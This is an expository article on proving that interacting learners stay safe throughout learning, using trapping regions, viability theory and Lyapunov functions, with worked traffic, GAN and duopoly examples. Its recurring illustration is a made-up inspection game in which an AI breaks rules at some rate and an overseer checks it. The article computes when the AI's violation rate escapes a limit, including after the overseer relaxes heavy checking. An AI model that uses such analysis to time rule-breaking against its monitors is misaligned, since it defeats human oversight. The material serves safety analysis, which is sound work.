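# Safety along every learning path: invariant sets, viability theory and reachability for interacting learners

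## What does it mean for a learning process to be safe along its whole path?

A system of learners that adapt to one another is path-safe, for a given range of starting points, if the learners never pass through a dangerous combination of behaviours while learning. This is separate from whether they eventually settle down. The subject draws on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how a state moves under a fixed law.

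Most work on interacting learners is about where they end up, usually a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An engineer may care less about reaching an equilibrium than about what happens during learning. In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) give the example of four neighbouring road junctions, each with a controller that learns how to divide a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic to shorten its own queues. The controllers disturb one another and might keep readjusting forever. That is tolerable as long as neither direction ever gets so little green time that its cars and pedestrians are stuck. Czechowski and Oliehoek therefore require at least 20 seconds of green for each direction throughout learning.

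### States, rules and paths

The joint state is everything that changes during learning and matters for safety. In the traffic case it is a list of four numbers, the green time each junction gives to its first direction. For two neural networks in training it would include all the weights of both.

A learning rule is the map or differential equation by which a learner updates its strategy or parameters. In the notation of Czechowski and Oliehoek, learner i moves from strategy x_i to x_i + γF_i(x_1, …, x_n), where γ is a step size and F_i is the direction of the learner's update. For a gradient learner, F_i is the gradient of its expected reward with respect to its own strategy. The difficulty is that F_i depends on every learner's strategy, so a rule that would climb steadily to an optimum in a fixed environment has to track a moving one when the environment is learning too. As γ shrinks,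 the steps approach the smooth motion x' = F(x), where x' is the rate of change of x over time.

A learning path is the sequence or curve of joint states that the rules produce from a given start. The unsafe set consists of the joint states that must never occur on the path.

The joint state must include any memory the learners carry, which is easy to leave out. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of past payoffs, for example, or a forecast of the opponent's next move. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, call learners with such auxiliary states "higher-order". A pair of them can return to exactly the same strategies they held earlier and then move in the opposite direction, because their forecasts have changed. A guarantee based on the strategies alone would therefore be useless for such learners.

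A safety condition can apply to the learners' strategies or parameters, or to the world in which they act while they learn. The 20-second rule is a condition on strategies. "No pedestrian ever waits more than three minutes" would be a condition on the world, and it depends on the traffic as well as the lights. Conditions on strategies tend to be easier to prove, since they may need no model of the traffic beyond its effect on learning, but they are proxies for what people care about. The two kinds of condition differ most when strategies are probabilities, as a small game illustrates.

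### The inspection example

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes inspection games as games in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules which that party has an incentive to break. Arms control is a standard application. In a made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, an overseer checks an AI system's work in a share x of rounds, and the AI breaks a rule in a share y. Checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and catching a violation raises it by 10. A violation gives the AI a payoff of 1 if the overseer doesn't check and -4 if it does. The overseer gets 0 when it doesn't check, and the AI gets 0 when it complies. The joint state is the pair (x, y), a point in the unit square, and the unsafe set is every point with y above 0.3.

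The expected payoff of checking is then 10y − 1. The expected payoff of violating is (1 − x) − 4x = 1 − 5x.

For the learning rule, take the replicator equation, which began as a model of natural selection. In the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give in their survey, the share of a strategy grows at a relative rate equal to its own payoff minus the average payoff. The overseer's average payoff is x(10y − 1), because not checking pays nothing. Checking therefore grows at the relative rate (10y − 1) − x(10y − 1), which is (1 − x)(10y − 1). The same step for the AI completes the pair:

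x' = x(1 − x)(10y − 1)

y' = y(1 − y)(1 − 5x)

The replicator equation comes from biology, but it also describes some forms of learning. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, point out that, under some plausible assumptions, reinforcement learning follows this equation in the limit of very small steps. Toonsi and Shamma recall another derivation, in which each learner adds up the payoff that every action would have earned so far and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those totals (the softmax function familiar from neural networks). Differentiating these probabilities gives the replicator equation.

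The checking rate x and the violation rate y remain constant at x = 0.2, y = 0.1, the game's Nash equilibrium. The overseer's checking rate there depends only on the AI's payoffs, and the AI's violation rate depends only on the overseer's. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) starts from this feature. Raising the AI's loss when caught from 4 to 9 therefore halves the equilibrium checking rate to 0.1 but leaves the violation rate at 0.1.

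The two learners do not approach this point either. When the AI violates in more than 10% of rounds, the overseer does better by checking, so it checks more. Once the checking rate passes 20%, the AI does better by complying, so it violates less. When violations fall below 10%, the overseer checks less, and eventually violations rise again. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) solves the general two-strategy case, which includes this game. A certain combination of x and y stays constant along every path, so the paths are closed loops around the equilibrium.

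Even at the equilibrium, the AI commits an unchecked violation in any one round with probability 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Over 50 independent rounds, the chance of at least one is about 98%. A proof that y never exceeds 0.3 would therefore guarantee a limit on the AI's strategy, but it would not rule out a single disastrous violation.

### A safe equilibrium, a safe average and a safe path

Calling a learning system safe can mean that its equilibrium is safe, that its average over time is safe, or that every state on its path is safe. In the inspection example, the equilibrium is safe because its violation rate is 0.1 and the limit is 0.3. But the equilibrium is a single point of the square, so its safety guarantees that a whole learning path is safe only if the path starts there.

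The average over every loop, whatever its size, is also safe. The logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) changes at the rate x'/(x(1 − x)), which equals 10y − 1. Over one complete loop of duration T, the overseer's rate x returns to its starting value, so the net change in the log odds is zero. That change is also the integral of 10y − 1 over the loop, which is 10 times the integral of y, minus T. The average of y is therefore exactly 0.1. The same calculation for the AI gives an average of exactly 0.2 for x.

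If the learners start at x = 0.01 and y = 0.1, the AI's violation rate is already at its equilibrium value, and the only problem is that the overseer is too lax. Numerical integration shows the violation rate climbing to about 0.39 before it falls. A whole loop takes about 10.3 units of time, and the rate is above 0.3 for about 1.3 of them, an eighth of the loop. An auditor who averaged the rate over the loop would correctly report 10%.

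If y never exceeds 0.3, its average cannot exceed 0.3. In general, this reasoning requires a convex safe set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, because otherwise the average of safe states can be unsafe. Even with a convex safe set, a safe average does not guarantee that the whole path is safe.

Much of the theory of learning in games is about averages. Its central measure is regret, which is how much less a learner earned in total than it would have by always playing the best single action in hindsight. By a classical result, learners with vanishing regret approach equilibrium on average in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) notes that the averaging built into regret leaves room for periodic or chaotic behaviour from day to day. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning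 in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, found that even the time average may fail to converge when payoffs vary periodically, like traffic over a day, while the equilibrium stays fixed. This can happen in the simplest such settings.

Poincaré recurrence did survive in their periodic games, meaning that from almost every starting point, the path returns again and again arbitrarily close to where it began. This is bad for safety because learners that enter the unsafe set early on will almost always make the same excursion again, so we cannot dismiss the first one as a start-up problem.

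### Learners that never arrive

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, that no uncoupled learning rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium across all games, even when every game considered has only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Almost any rule we would think of as adaptive is uncoupled, so we can't generally assume that a better learning rule would bring the players to equilibrium and consider only the path there.

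One of their two proofs uses a game of three players with two actions each, in which every player wants to mismatch the next. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with probability 1/2. Suppose player 1 moves slightly away from 1/2 while the others stay there. A slight change to player 3's payoffs alone would make this position the equilibrium, so a convergent rule must keep player 1 still there in the changed game. Player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, so it must stay still in the original game too. The same argument applies to the other two players. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have the negative real parts that stability requires.

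Hart and Mas-Colell set out the limits of their theorem. Some uncoupled rules converge in special families of games, such as zero-sum games, and others converge to correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate on a shared signal. Toonsi and Shamma add that the obstacle is uncoupledness combined with a lack of auxiliary states, which act as memory. With suitable memory, uncoupled learners can reach an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium if they start near it. Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games in which any rule that finds the equilibrium of one can never find that of the other, so the memory has to suit the game.

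*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) made a stronger claim, that in some games no dynamics, coupled or uncoupled, converge to the Nash equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) has since narrowed that claim. The proof relies on a game with coincidental ties among its payoffs and on a demanding notion of convergence. Without these, convergent rules exist. One is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but a player must first find the equilibrium, which is believed to be intractable in general. Nobody has found a rule that can be computed efficiently at each step and converges in every game, and Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none exists unless equilibria themselves turn out to be easy to compute. We therefore have no general grounds for assuming that learners will eventually reach an equilibrium under any rule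 they could run in practice.

Learning that does not converge can be chaotic rather than cyclic, meaning that tiny differences between paths grow exponentially. Sato and colleagues simulated a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one player a small payoff ε and the other −ε. With ε at zero, the simulated paths were regular. With ε at 0.25, three of the five starting points they tabulated gave chaotic paths, and at 0.5 four did. Regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that one cannot say in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. The average payoff still matched the equilibrium payoff, but payoffs at single steps deviated widely from it. A simulation from one starting point is therefore poor evidence about nearby ones, and a safety argument that consists of many simulations without failures has the same weakness.

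Path safety depends on the learning rule as well as the game, so a claim of path safety has to name the rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in cyclic two-by-two games, such as the inspection example, the equilibrium becomes stable if learners who imitate others observe two or more of them before switching. Under the replicator equation, where learners observe only one, the same payoffs produce loops.

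### Staying inside a set

If the learners may never settle, one can look for a region they do not leave. A set of joint states is forward invariant if every path that starts in it stays in it. If a forward invariant set contains the starting point and no unsafe state, the path is safe for all time, whether it converges, cycles or is chaotic.

Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on differential equations, lets us check a condition at the edge of a set instead of following every path forever, which the definition seems to require. Let K be a closed set and let paths follow x' = f(x), with f continuous and bounded. As stated in Aubin and Cellina's *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* (1982), every point of K has a path that stays in K forever if and only if, at every point x of K, the velocity f(x) lies in the contingent cone. A direction v belongs to the cone at x if there are arbitrarily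 short steps h for which the distance from x + hv to K is negligible compared with h. At points inside K, the cone contains every direction. On a smooth boundary, it contains only the directions that point into K or are tangent to the boundary.

The theorem guarantees only one path that stays in K, and some equations allow several paths from the same point. Under x' = 2√|x|, a state at 0 can stay there forever or leave along x = t². The velocity at 0 is zero, so the set of all x ≤ 0 passes the test even though the second path leaves it. The usual remedy is to require f to be Lipschitz, meaning that the velocities of nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Each starting point then has only one path, so every path that starts in K stays there, and K is forward invariant. The equations of the inspection example meet this requirement.

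In the example, the motion at each edge of the unit square runs along that edge (at x = 0, for instance, x' = 0), so the square passes the test and is invariant, as it must be if x and y are to remain probabilities. The safe region, the part of the square with y ≤ 0.3, is not invariant. On its upper edge, the AI's rate changes by 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 5x), which is positive wherever x is below 0.2, so the motion along the left-hand fifth of that edge points into the unsafe set. Lowering the limit on y does not help, because any constant limit strictly between 0 and 1 fails for the same values of x.

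Some starting points still lead to safe paths. From x = 0.05 and y = 0.1, for example, the violation rate peaks at about 0.25 and the loop stays safe forever. The safe region contains invariant sets, but their edges are curved, and a state can be safe now without belonging to one of them. Much of the work in this field goes into finding sets of the right shape. When learners move in finite steps, a long enough step can also jump across an edge where every arrow points inward.

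### For all inputs, or for some

So far both learning rules were known exactly, so each starting point had a single path. Usually the system also has an input that is not fixed in advance, which may be a control that a designer can still choose, a disturbance, or the behavior of a learner whose rule nobody knows. Different inputs can produce different paths from the same starting point, so "the system stays safe" can mean that it stays safe for every input or for at least one. In the inspection example, suppose that the AI follows its replicator equation, while the overseer's checking rate x is the input and may take any value at any time.

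| Question | Quantifiers | Answer in the inspection example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance: do all paths stay safe? | For every input, at every time | Only from y = 0. If the overseer never checks, any positive violation rate eventually passes 0.3. |
| Viability: can some control keep the path safe? | For some input, at every time | From every y up to 0.3. The overseer holds x at 0.2 or more, and y cannot rise. |
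| Reachability: which states can occur at all? | For some input, at some time | From y = 0.1, any rate strictly between 0 and 1. With no checking, y reaches 0.3 after 1.35 units of time. |

With the same payoffs and the same limit, almost no starting state is safe in one row, while every starting state below the limit is safe in the next. The results differ because the first row requires safety whatever the overseer does, while the next lets us choose what the overseer does. Theiatter result also assumes that the overseer can change its checking rate instantly. If it can change the rate only slowly, there are some states below 0.3 from which it can no longer keep the process within the limit.

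Nagumo's condition likewise has two versions, because with an input each state has a set of possible velocities instead of one. Aubin and Cellina prove that, under regularity and convexity conditions, a safe path exists from every point of K exactly when at least one possible velocity at each point lies in the contingent cone. Invariance requires every possible velocity at each point to lie in the cone.

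The largest invariant part of the safe region contains exactly the states from which no input can reach the unsafe set, so one can find it by computing the states that can reach the unsafe set and keeping the rest. Viability takes more care because the input includes a control that works to keep the system safe. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* compares eight ways of computing reachable states, forward from a start or backward from a target, at one moment or over a whole interval (a "tube"). If one treats the input as a worst case, any of the forward or backward constructions works. If one treats it as a best case, as with a control that works for safety, only the backward tube is always correct. Every available control may lead into the unsafe set, but at different states and different times, and a method that looks for one state or time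 common to them all will then miss the danger.

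## How can known learners be shown never to leave a region?

If we know the learning rules, we can propose a region and test whether learning stays inside it. Czechowski and Oliehoek do this with trapping regions, which are standard in the study of dynamical systems but, to their knowledge, had not been applied directly to learning. All learners update at once, so the joint state moves in one step from x to x + γF(x). A trapping region is a compact (closed and bounded) set T such that x + γF(x) lies in the interior of T for every x in T. A path that starts in T therefore never leaves it.

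Requiring one step to map T into its own interior is stricter than forward invariance, because a state on the boundary has to move off it. The stricter condition also tolerates small errors. The image of T is compact, so there is a gap between it and the boundary of T, and a disturbance smaller than this gap cannot push any state out of T.

A convex trapping region also contains an equilibrium of the learning rule, a point where F is zero. This follows from Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. So if a convex region contains no equilibrium, we can rule it out as a trapping region.

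### From the whole region to its faces

Nobody can check every state in T one by one, but when steps are small, a path can only leave from a state close to the boundary. Czechowski and Oliehoek concentrate on boxes, which allow each coordinate of the joint state an interval of values. A box has two faces per coordinate, one at the coordinate's lowest value and one at its highest. The test requires F_i to be positive everywhere on the lower face of coordinate i and negative everywhere on the upper face. The other components of F don't matter there, since they only move the state along the face.

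These signs are enough if γ is small, and we can work out how small. Let m be the smallest inward push, meaning the smallest size of F_i anywhere on the two faces of coordinate i, taken over all coordinates. Let M be the largest size of any component of F in the box, and L a Lipschitz constant for F, so that moving a distance d changes F by at most Ld. Within a distance m/L of a face, the learners must still be moving away from it. A state further off could cross the face only by moving more than m/L in one step, and no coordinate moves by more than γM. The box is therefore a trapping region whenever

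γ < m / (L M).

The extended version of the paper includes a model of two competing firms that is simple enough to check by hand. Each firm adjusts its output along the gradient of its own profit, which gives F₁ = 0.5 − 2x₁ − 0.2x₂ and F₂ = 0.5 − 0.1x₁ − 2x₂. The candidate box keeps x₁ between 0.15 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so that neither firm ever stops producing. F₁ lies between 0.14 and 0.18 on the lower face of x₁ and between −0.16 and −0.12 on the upper face. F₂ lies between 0.27 and 0.285 on the lower face of x₂ and between −0.13 and −0.115 on the upper face. F therefore points into the box on every face, with m = 0.115 and M = 0.285. Czechowski and Oliehoek use L = 4.3, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.094 on γ.

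They report a limit of 0.0025, which is almost forty times stricter, probably because their program uses quantities it finds while subdividing the faces, and these can understate m. The stricter limit is still valid, but a designer who relied on it would make the firms learn far more slowly than safety requires.

### Proving a sign on a whole face

In the firms' model F is linear, so its extremes lie at the corners. For other rules, Czechowski and Oliehoek give an algorithm that needs only F and an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant. It starts with a whole face as a single cell and evaluates F_i at the cell's centre. If the value is zero or has the wrong sign, the box is not a trapping region and the algorithm stops. If |F_i| at the centre exceeds L times half the cell's diameter, F_i cannot change sign in the cell, so the algorithm discards the cell as verified. Otherwise it halves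 the cell across its longest side and repeats the test on each half. Once no cells remain on any face, the sign conditions are proved.

If the box is a trapping region, the algorithm always finishes. It can run forever if F_i reaches zero at a point on a face without changing sign, because the cells around that point never pass.

For N coordinates, the paper states that the amount of computation is of order N × (log(L/2m))^(N−1), but this formula multiplies numbers of halvings when it should multiply numbers of pieces. The proof observes that cells need about log(L/2m) halvings in each of the face's N − 1 directions. Since h halvings cut a side into 2^h pieces, each face has about (L/2m)^(N−1) cells. If L/2m is 64 and the face has three dimensions, six halvings in each direction give 6³ = 216 by the published formula, whereas the face contains 64³ = 262,144 cells. The algorithm often needs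 fewer cells because it refines only where the push is weak compared with L, but it has to create all of them if the push equals m over the whole face.

Another way is to bound F over a whole face. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do this for physical systems steered by a neural network. They use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and returns a range certain to contain the true values. One evaluation of an enlarged system, with two equations per coordinate, covers every face of the box and allows for bounded disturbances. They demonstrate this on an eight-dimensional system. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) describes a version that evaluates the faces in parallel on a graphics processor.

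The sign conditions are essentially the same for learners, so the method should work for them too. However, the computed ranges may be wider than the true ones, and an invariant box can then fail the test.

### Two learners that circle each other

Czechowski and Oliehoek's first example imitates a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce fake data and another learns to detect it. Here each learner has a single number, ψ or θ. Their losses are ψ⁴ + εψθ and θ⁴ − εψθ, where ε sets how strongly they affect each other. Gradient descent by each on its own loss gives

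F₁ = −4ψ³ − εθ

F₂ = −4θ³ + εψ.

The terms with ε turn the state around the equilibrium at (0, 0), and the cubic terms pull it inwards. Very close to the equilibrium the cubic terms are negligible, so each step almost follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle. Learners that start this close spiral outwards to a cycle, while learners that start outside the cycle spiral inwards towards it. No learner reaches the equilibrium unless it starts there.

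The authors ran the subdivision algorithm on squares centred on the equilibrium. For the square from −0.1 to 0.1 in both coordinates, it reported a trapping region at ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and failure at 0.05. For the square from −0.2 to 0.2, it succeeded at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 and failed at 0.2. (The paper prints both squares with the exponent 4, as if there were four coordinates, but the system has two.)

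A short calculation explains nearly all of this. Take a square of half-width w. On the face ψ = w, F₁ equals −4w³ − εθ and must be negative for every θ from −w to w. The hardest case is θ = −w, which requires εw < 4w³. The other three faces give the same condition by symmetry. The square is therefore a trapping region for small enough γ exactly when

w > √ε / 2.

For w = 0.1 this means ε below 0.04, and for w = 0.2, ε below 0.16. Czechowski and Oliehoek also prove by hand that w = √ε works, which is twice the width needed.

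Only the success at w = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, which lies exactly on the threshold, doesn't fit. At one corner of each face the inward push is 0.004 − 0.004 = 0, so this square is not a trapping region for any γ. In exact arithmetic the algorithm would keep halving the cell at that corner forever. The paper reports an upper limit on γ of 0.0017 at ε = 0.03 but only 10⁻¹⁷ here, which almost certainly comes from rounding error. Czechowski and Oliehoek say that a rigorous check needs sufficient numerical precision. A program whose output is meant to count as a proof should round every result in the unfavourable direction.

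The squares are also very loose, and a trapping region may give little information about where in it the learners actually go. With ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.001, the smallest trapping square has a half-width of 0.087 by the formula above, while balancing the outward drift against the cubic pull gives the cycle a radius of roughly ε√(γ/6), or 0.0004.

### Traffic lights in a simulator

Often there is no formula for F, and one can only run the learners and observe their updates. For such cases, Czechowski and Oliehoek offer a second algorithm, which evaluates F at a grid of points on every face of the box and checks that F points inward at each of them. Passing this check is evidence that the box is a trapping region. It becomes a proof, for small enough γ, if L is below m*/D, where m* is the smallest inward component of F at the samples and D is the greatest distance from any point of a face to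 the nearest sample. Under this bound, F must also point inward between the samples.

They applied this to the four road junctions from the earlier example, using the traffic simulator SUMO. The junctions form a rectangle with 200-metre sides. Each simulated episode lasts two hours, and each controller's penalty is the total time vehicles spend on the roads leading into its junction. A new vehicle appears on each outer lane every ten seconds, or every five on the busiest stream. The controllers estimate their gradients by changing the green time by 0.1 seconds, and learn with γ = 10⁻⁶.

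With a 60-second cycle, the 20-second minimum for both directions corresponds to a box where all four green times are between 20 and 40 seconds. Each of the box's eight faces has three dimensions, so five grid values per dimension give 125 samples per face, and every sample passed. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, whereas 500 steps of a single learning path took about eight hours and could use only one processor. The paper also plots four paths that start on the boundary of the box, and all stay inside.

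Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude that every path that starts in the box stays there. Their data are good evidence of safety but don't guarantee it, because they report neither L nor m* and so never show that the Lipschitz condition holds. If the grid runs from edge to edge, the samples are 5 seconds apart and D is about 4.3 seconds. The condition then requires that a one-second change in the green times never alters an update by more than about a quarter of the smallest push observed. That may be true, but the simulator moves individual vehicles, so a tiny change in a light's timing may make one of them miss a green phase and produce a jump in the total delay. Estimating a gradient over 0.1 seconds multiplies such a jump by ten. Readers would also need L and m* to check whether γ = 10⁻⁶ is small enough.

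### Why the inspection example has no trap

In the inspection example, no box with all its faces strictly inside the unit square can be a trapping region. The violation rate y rises when the checking rate x is below 0.2 and falls when x is above 0.2. For the box to be a trapping region, y must fall everywhere on its upper y-face and rise everywhere on its lower y-face, so x must be above 0.2 on the upper face and below 0.2 on the lower one. This is impossible because both faces cover the same range of x. The conditions on the x-faces are incompatible for the same reason, since y would have to be above 0.1 on one face and below 0.1 on the other.

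Changing the region's shape would not make it a trapping region. In log odds, u = log(x/(1 − x)) and v = log(y/(1 − y)), the dynamics are u' = 10y − 1 and v' = 1 − 5x. Since u' depends only on v and v' depends only on u, the flow preserves the area of any region it moves. A trapping region would have to move into its own interior, which would reduce its area.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that no closed set of fully mixed strategies can be asymptotically stable under "follow the regularized leader" in any finite game. Learners in this family choose the mixed strategy with the best accumulated payoff after subtracting a penalty that discourages extreme choices. With an entropy penalty, they are the softmax learners behind the replicator equation. The result holds because such learning preserves volume in the space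 of accumulated payoffs, whereas asymptotic stability requires paths that start near the set to stay near it and converge to it.

If the overseer and the AI update their log odds in steps of size γ, each step multiplies small areas by 1 + 50γ²x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This factor is above 1 at every step size, so taking smaller steps doesn't stop discrete learning from expanding regions.

The inspection example has invariant sets, such as the area enclosed by any of its loops. Paths that start on a loop follow it without moving inwards, so the area it encloses is invariant but not trapping.

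### What the payoffs alone can show

The volume argument does not apply to a trapping region that touches the edge of the strategy space. Some of these regions can be found from the payoffs alone, without a Lipschitz constant or sampling. The method uses a graph with one node for each combination of pure actions and an arrow wherever a single player can change its action without losing payoff. A set of nodes is closed under better replies if no arrow leaves it. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, credit this idea to Ritzberger and Weibull.

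In the inspection example, the arrows form a cycle through all four nodes, so only the full set is closed. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, prove that when every node can be reached from every other by following arrows, replicator dynamics have no attractor smaller than the whole strategy space. This also rules out trapping regions that touch the edges of the square. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, note that every two-by-two game with such a cycle is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

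Other games have a smaller closed set. Boone and Mertikopoulos consider sets that allow each player certain actions, in any combination. They prove that such a set is closed under better replies if and only if the strategies that use only those actions are stable and attracting under regularized learning. The result covers learning in discrete steps and learners that see only the payoffs of the actions they took. With softmax learning, the distance to the set shrinks exponentially in the sum of the step sizes.

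When feedback is random, the guarantee holds only with a probability that approaches 1 as the starting point gets closer to the set. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) extends the equivalence to a continuous-time model with noise, but points out that it fails for two other noisy versions of the replicator equation. In one of them, strong enough noise makes every pure strategy stable in any game.

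A guarantee that holds only for paths starting "near enough" to their destination is too vague to ensure safety along the way. Suppose that a regulator pays the overseer 2 for each check, so that checking is always the better choice. The combination of checking and complying is then closed under better replies, and every path that starts strictly inside the square converges to it. If the violation rate y starts at 0.1 and the checking rate x starts at 0.01, violations peak at about 0.21, which is below the safety limit of 0.3. If x starts at 0.001 instead, they peak at about 0.33, which is above the limit. The payoffs correctly identify where both paths end, but not that the second path becomes unsafe before it gets there. The face conditions do give a usable region, the box of states with x at least 0.2 and y at most 0.3. This box is invariant in the changed game because checking always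 rises and violations cannot rise once x has reached 0.2.

Sets that don't allow their actions in every combination are harder to check, because the direction of the arrows may not show whether learners stay nearby. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved a conjecture that the smallest closed sets always correspond to the attractors of the replicator equation. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a three-player game, with two actions per player, in which a closed set covers three faces of the cube of strategies. Near the middle of one face, the third player gains by moving away from the set before the other two have moved to another part of it, so paths that start arbitrarily close to the set can drift away. No arrow leaves the set, but arrows compare only pure actions, and the players here are mixing.

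Abbadi and colleagues fix this with a test that uses payoff sizes. For each pair of action combinations, β inside the set and α outside it, the test adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from its action in β to its action in α. If the sum is negative for every such pair, the set is an attractor. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of action combinations, which itself grows exponentially with the number of players.

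Their proof for the replicator equation tracks W, the total probability of all combinations outside the set, and it can be turned into an explicit region. Suppose that every sum from inside to outside is at most −c, and every sum between two outside combinations is at most C. Their formula for the rate of change of W then gives

W' ≤ −cW(1 − W) + CW²,

which is negative whenever W is positive and below c/(c + C). In the inspection game with paid checks, c is 1 and C is 11, so W keeps falling once it is below 1/12. The overseer must then be checking while the AI complies in more than 92% of rounds from the start, whereas the box found from the face conditions only needs a checking rate of 20% and a violation rate of at most 30%.

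## What can Lyapunov functions prove when learning never settles?

The inspection example has no trapping region, yet some of its paths stay safe forever, and a Lyapunov function can identify them. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the joint state that never increases along paths. If V starts at or below some level c, it stays there, so the level set of all states with V ≤ c is forward invariant. A safety proof then needs a level set that contains the starting point and no unsafe state. In continuous time, V changes at the rate ∇V · F, where ∇V is its gradient, so we can check that this rate is never positive without following any path.

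None of this shows where a path ends up. A ball rolling in a frictionless bowl keeps its total energy, so it can't get over a rim that is too high for that energy, but it never comes to rest. Friction would bring it to rest by reducing the energy. Proofs of convergence likewise need a stronger condition on V, usually that it has its minimum at the equilibrium and strictly decreases everywhere else.

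### Does the system have to converge?

Czechowski and Oliehoek argue that Lyapunov methods apply only to systems that converge at least locally, because the existence of a Lyapunov function implies a locally attracting equilibrium. This is one of their two reasons for preferring trapping regions. The argument is correct for the strict Lyapunov functions used in convergence proofs, but not for functions that merely never increase.

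Aubin (1988), in *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions*, uses the broader definition and allows V to be infinite. Let V be 0 on a closed set K and infinite outside it. If the dynamics are Lipschitz, V never increases along any path exactly when K is forward invariant. Every trapping region therefore has a Lyapunov function under the broader definition, even if the paths inside it never converge, but this function does not help find K.

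A more useful condition in the same paper is V' ≤ b − aV, with a and b positive. It implies

V(t) ≤ b/a + (V(0) − b/a)e^(−at).

V may rise while it is below b/a, so paths can cycle or behave chaotically there. But once paths enter the set where V ≤ b/a, they can't leave it, and paths from outside approach it exponentially fast.

Czechowski and Oliehoek's own example of two learners that circle each other is a good test, because almost none of its paths converge. Let r be the distance from the equilibrium. One learning step changes r² by

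−8γ(ψ⁴ + θ⁴) + γ²|F|².

The first term is the inward pull and the second is the overshoot from taking a finite step. Since ψ⁴ + θ⁴ is at least r⁴/2 and |F| is at most εr + 4r³, r falls whenever 2r > √γ(ε + 4r²). With ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.001, this holds for every r from 0.0005 to 15. All paths that start within a distance of 15 therefore end up in a disc of radius 0.0005 and stay there. So a Lyapunov function works in this example, and it bounds where the learners end up far more tightly than a box does, since the smallest trapping square for the same learners is more than 170 times as wide as the disc.

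Czechowski and Oliehoek's other reason is that the Lyapunov method they compare with takes more computation, because it has to evaluate the learning rule over a whole domain, while a trapping region only needs checks on its boundary. But if we only want one level set, we only need to check that V is decreasing at every point on the surface V = c. This is the face condition from the previous section applied to a curved surface, and Czechowski and Oliehoek note that their condition extends to such surfaces. The practical advantage of a Lyapunov function is that it supplies a family of nested candidate regions, which may have the right shape when boxes do not.

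### A conserved quantity in the inspection example

For the inspection example, the right shape comes from

Q = x(1 − x)⁴ · y(1 − y)⁹.

Along a path, the logarithm of x(1 − x)⁴ changes at the rate (1 − x)(10y − 1) − 4x(10y − 1) = (1 − 5x)(10y − 1). The logarithm of y(1 − y)⁹ changes at the rate (1 − y)(1 − 5x) − 9y(1 − 5x) = (1 − 5x)(1 − 10y). These rates cancel, so Q is constant, and −ln Q is a Lyapunov function that never falls.

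Q is largest at the equilibrium, where it is about 0.0032, and falls to zero at the edges of the square. On every loop, the violation rate peaks at x = 0.2, where x(1 − x)⁴ reaches its maximum of 0.0819. Q's other factor is 0.0121 at the safety limit, y = 0.3, so the loop that just touches the limit has Q ≈ 0.0819 × 0.0121 ≈ 0.00099. A path strictly inside the square avoids the limit exactly when its Q exceeds this value.

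| Start (x, y) | Q | Peak violation rate | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.0022 | 0.20 | Yes |
| (0.05, 0.1) | 0.0016 | 0.25 | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.0006 | 0.35 | No |
| (0.01, 0.1) | 0.0004 | 0.39 | No |

The third row shows that heavy initial checking can be unsafe. The overseer starts by checking 60% of the work, which pushes the violation rate down to about 0.8%. Checking is then rarely worthwhile, so the overseer cuts it to about 1.6%, and violations surge to 35% before checking recovers. With an initial violation rate of 10%, only initial checking rates between about 3% and 53% are safe. The start at (0.2, 0.2) is safe despite having twice that initial violation rate, because the violation rate is already at the peak of its loop.

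Aubin proves that, under regularity conditions, any nonnegative function has a smallest Lyapunov function that is nowhere below it. For the violation rate y, this Lyapunov function is the highest rate that the path will reach from now on. In the inspection example, this is the peak of the current loop, and Q determines it.

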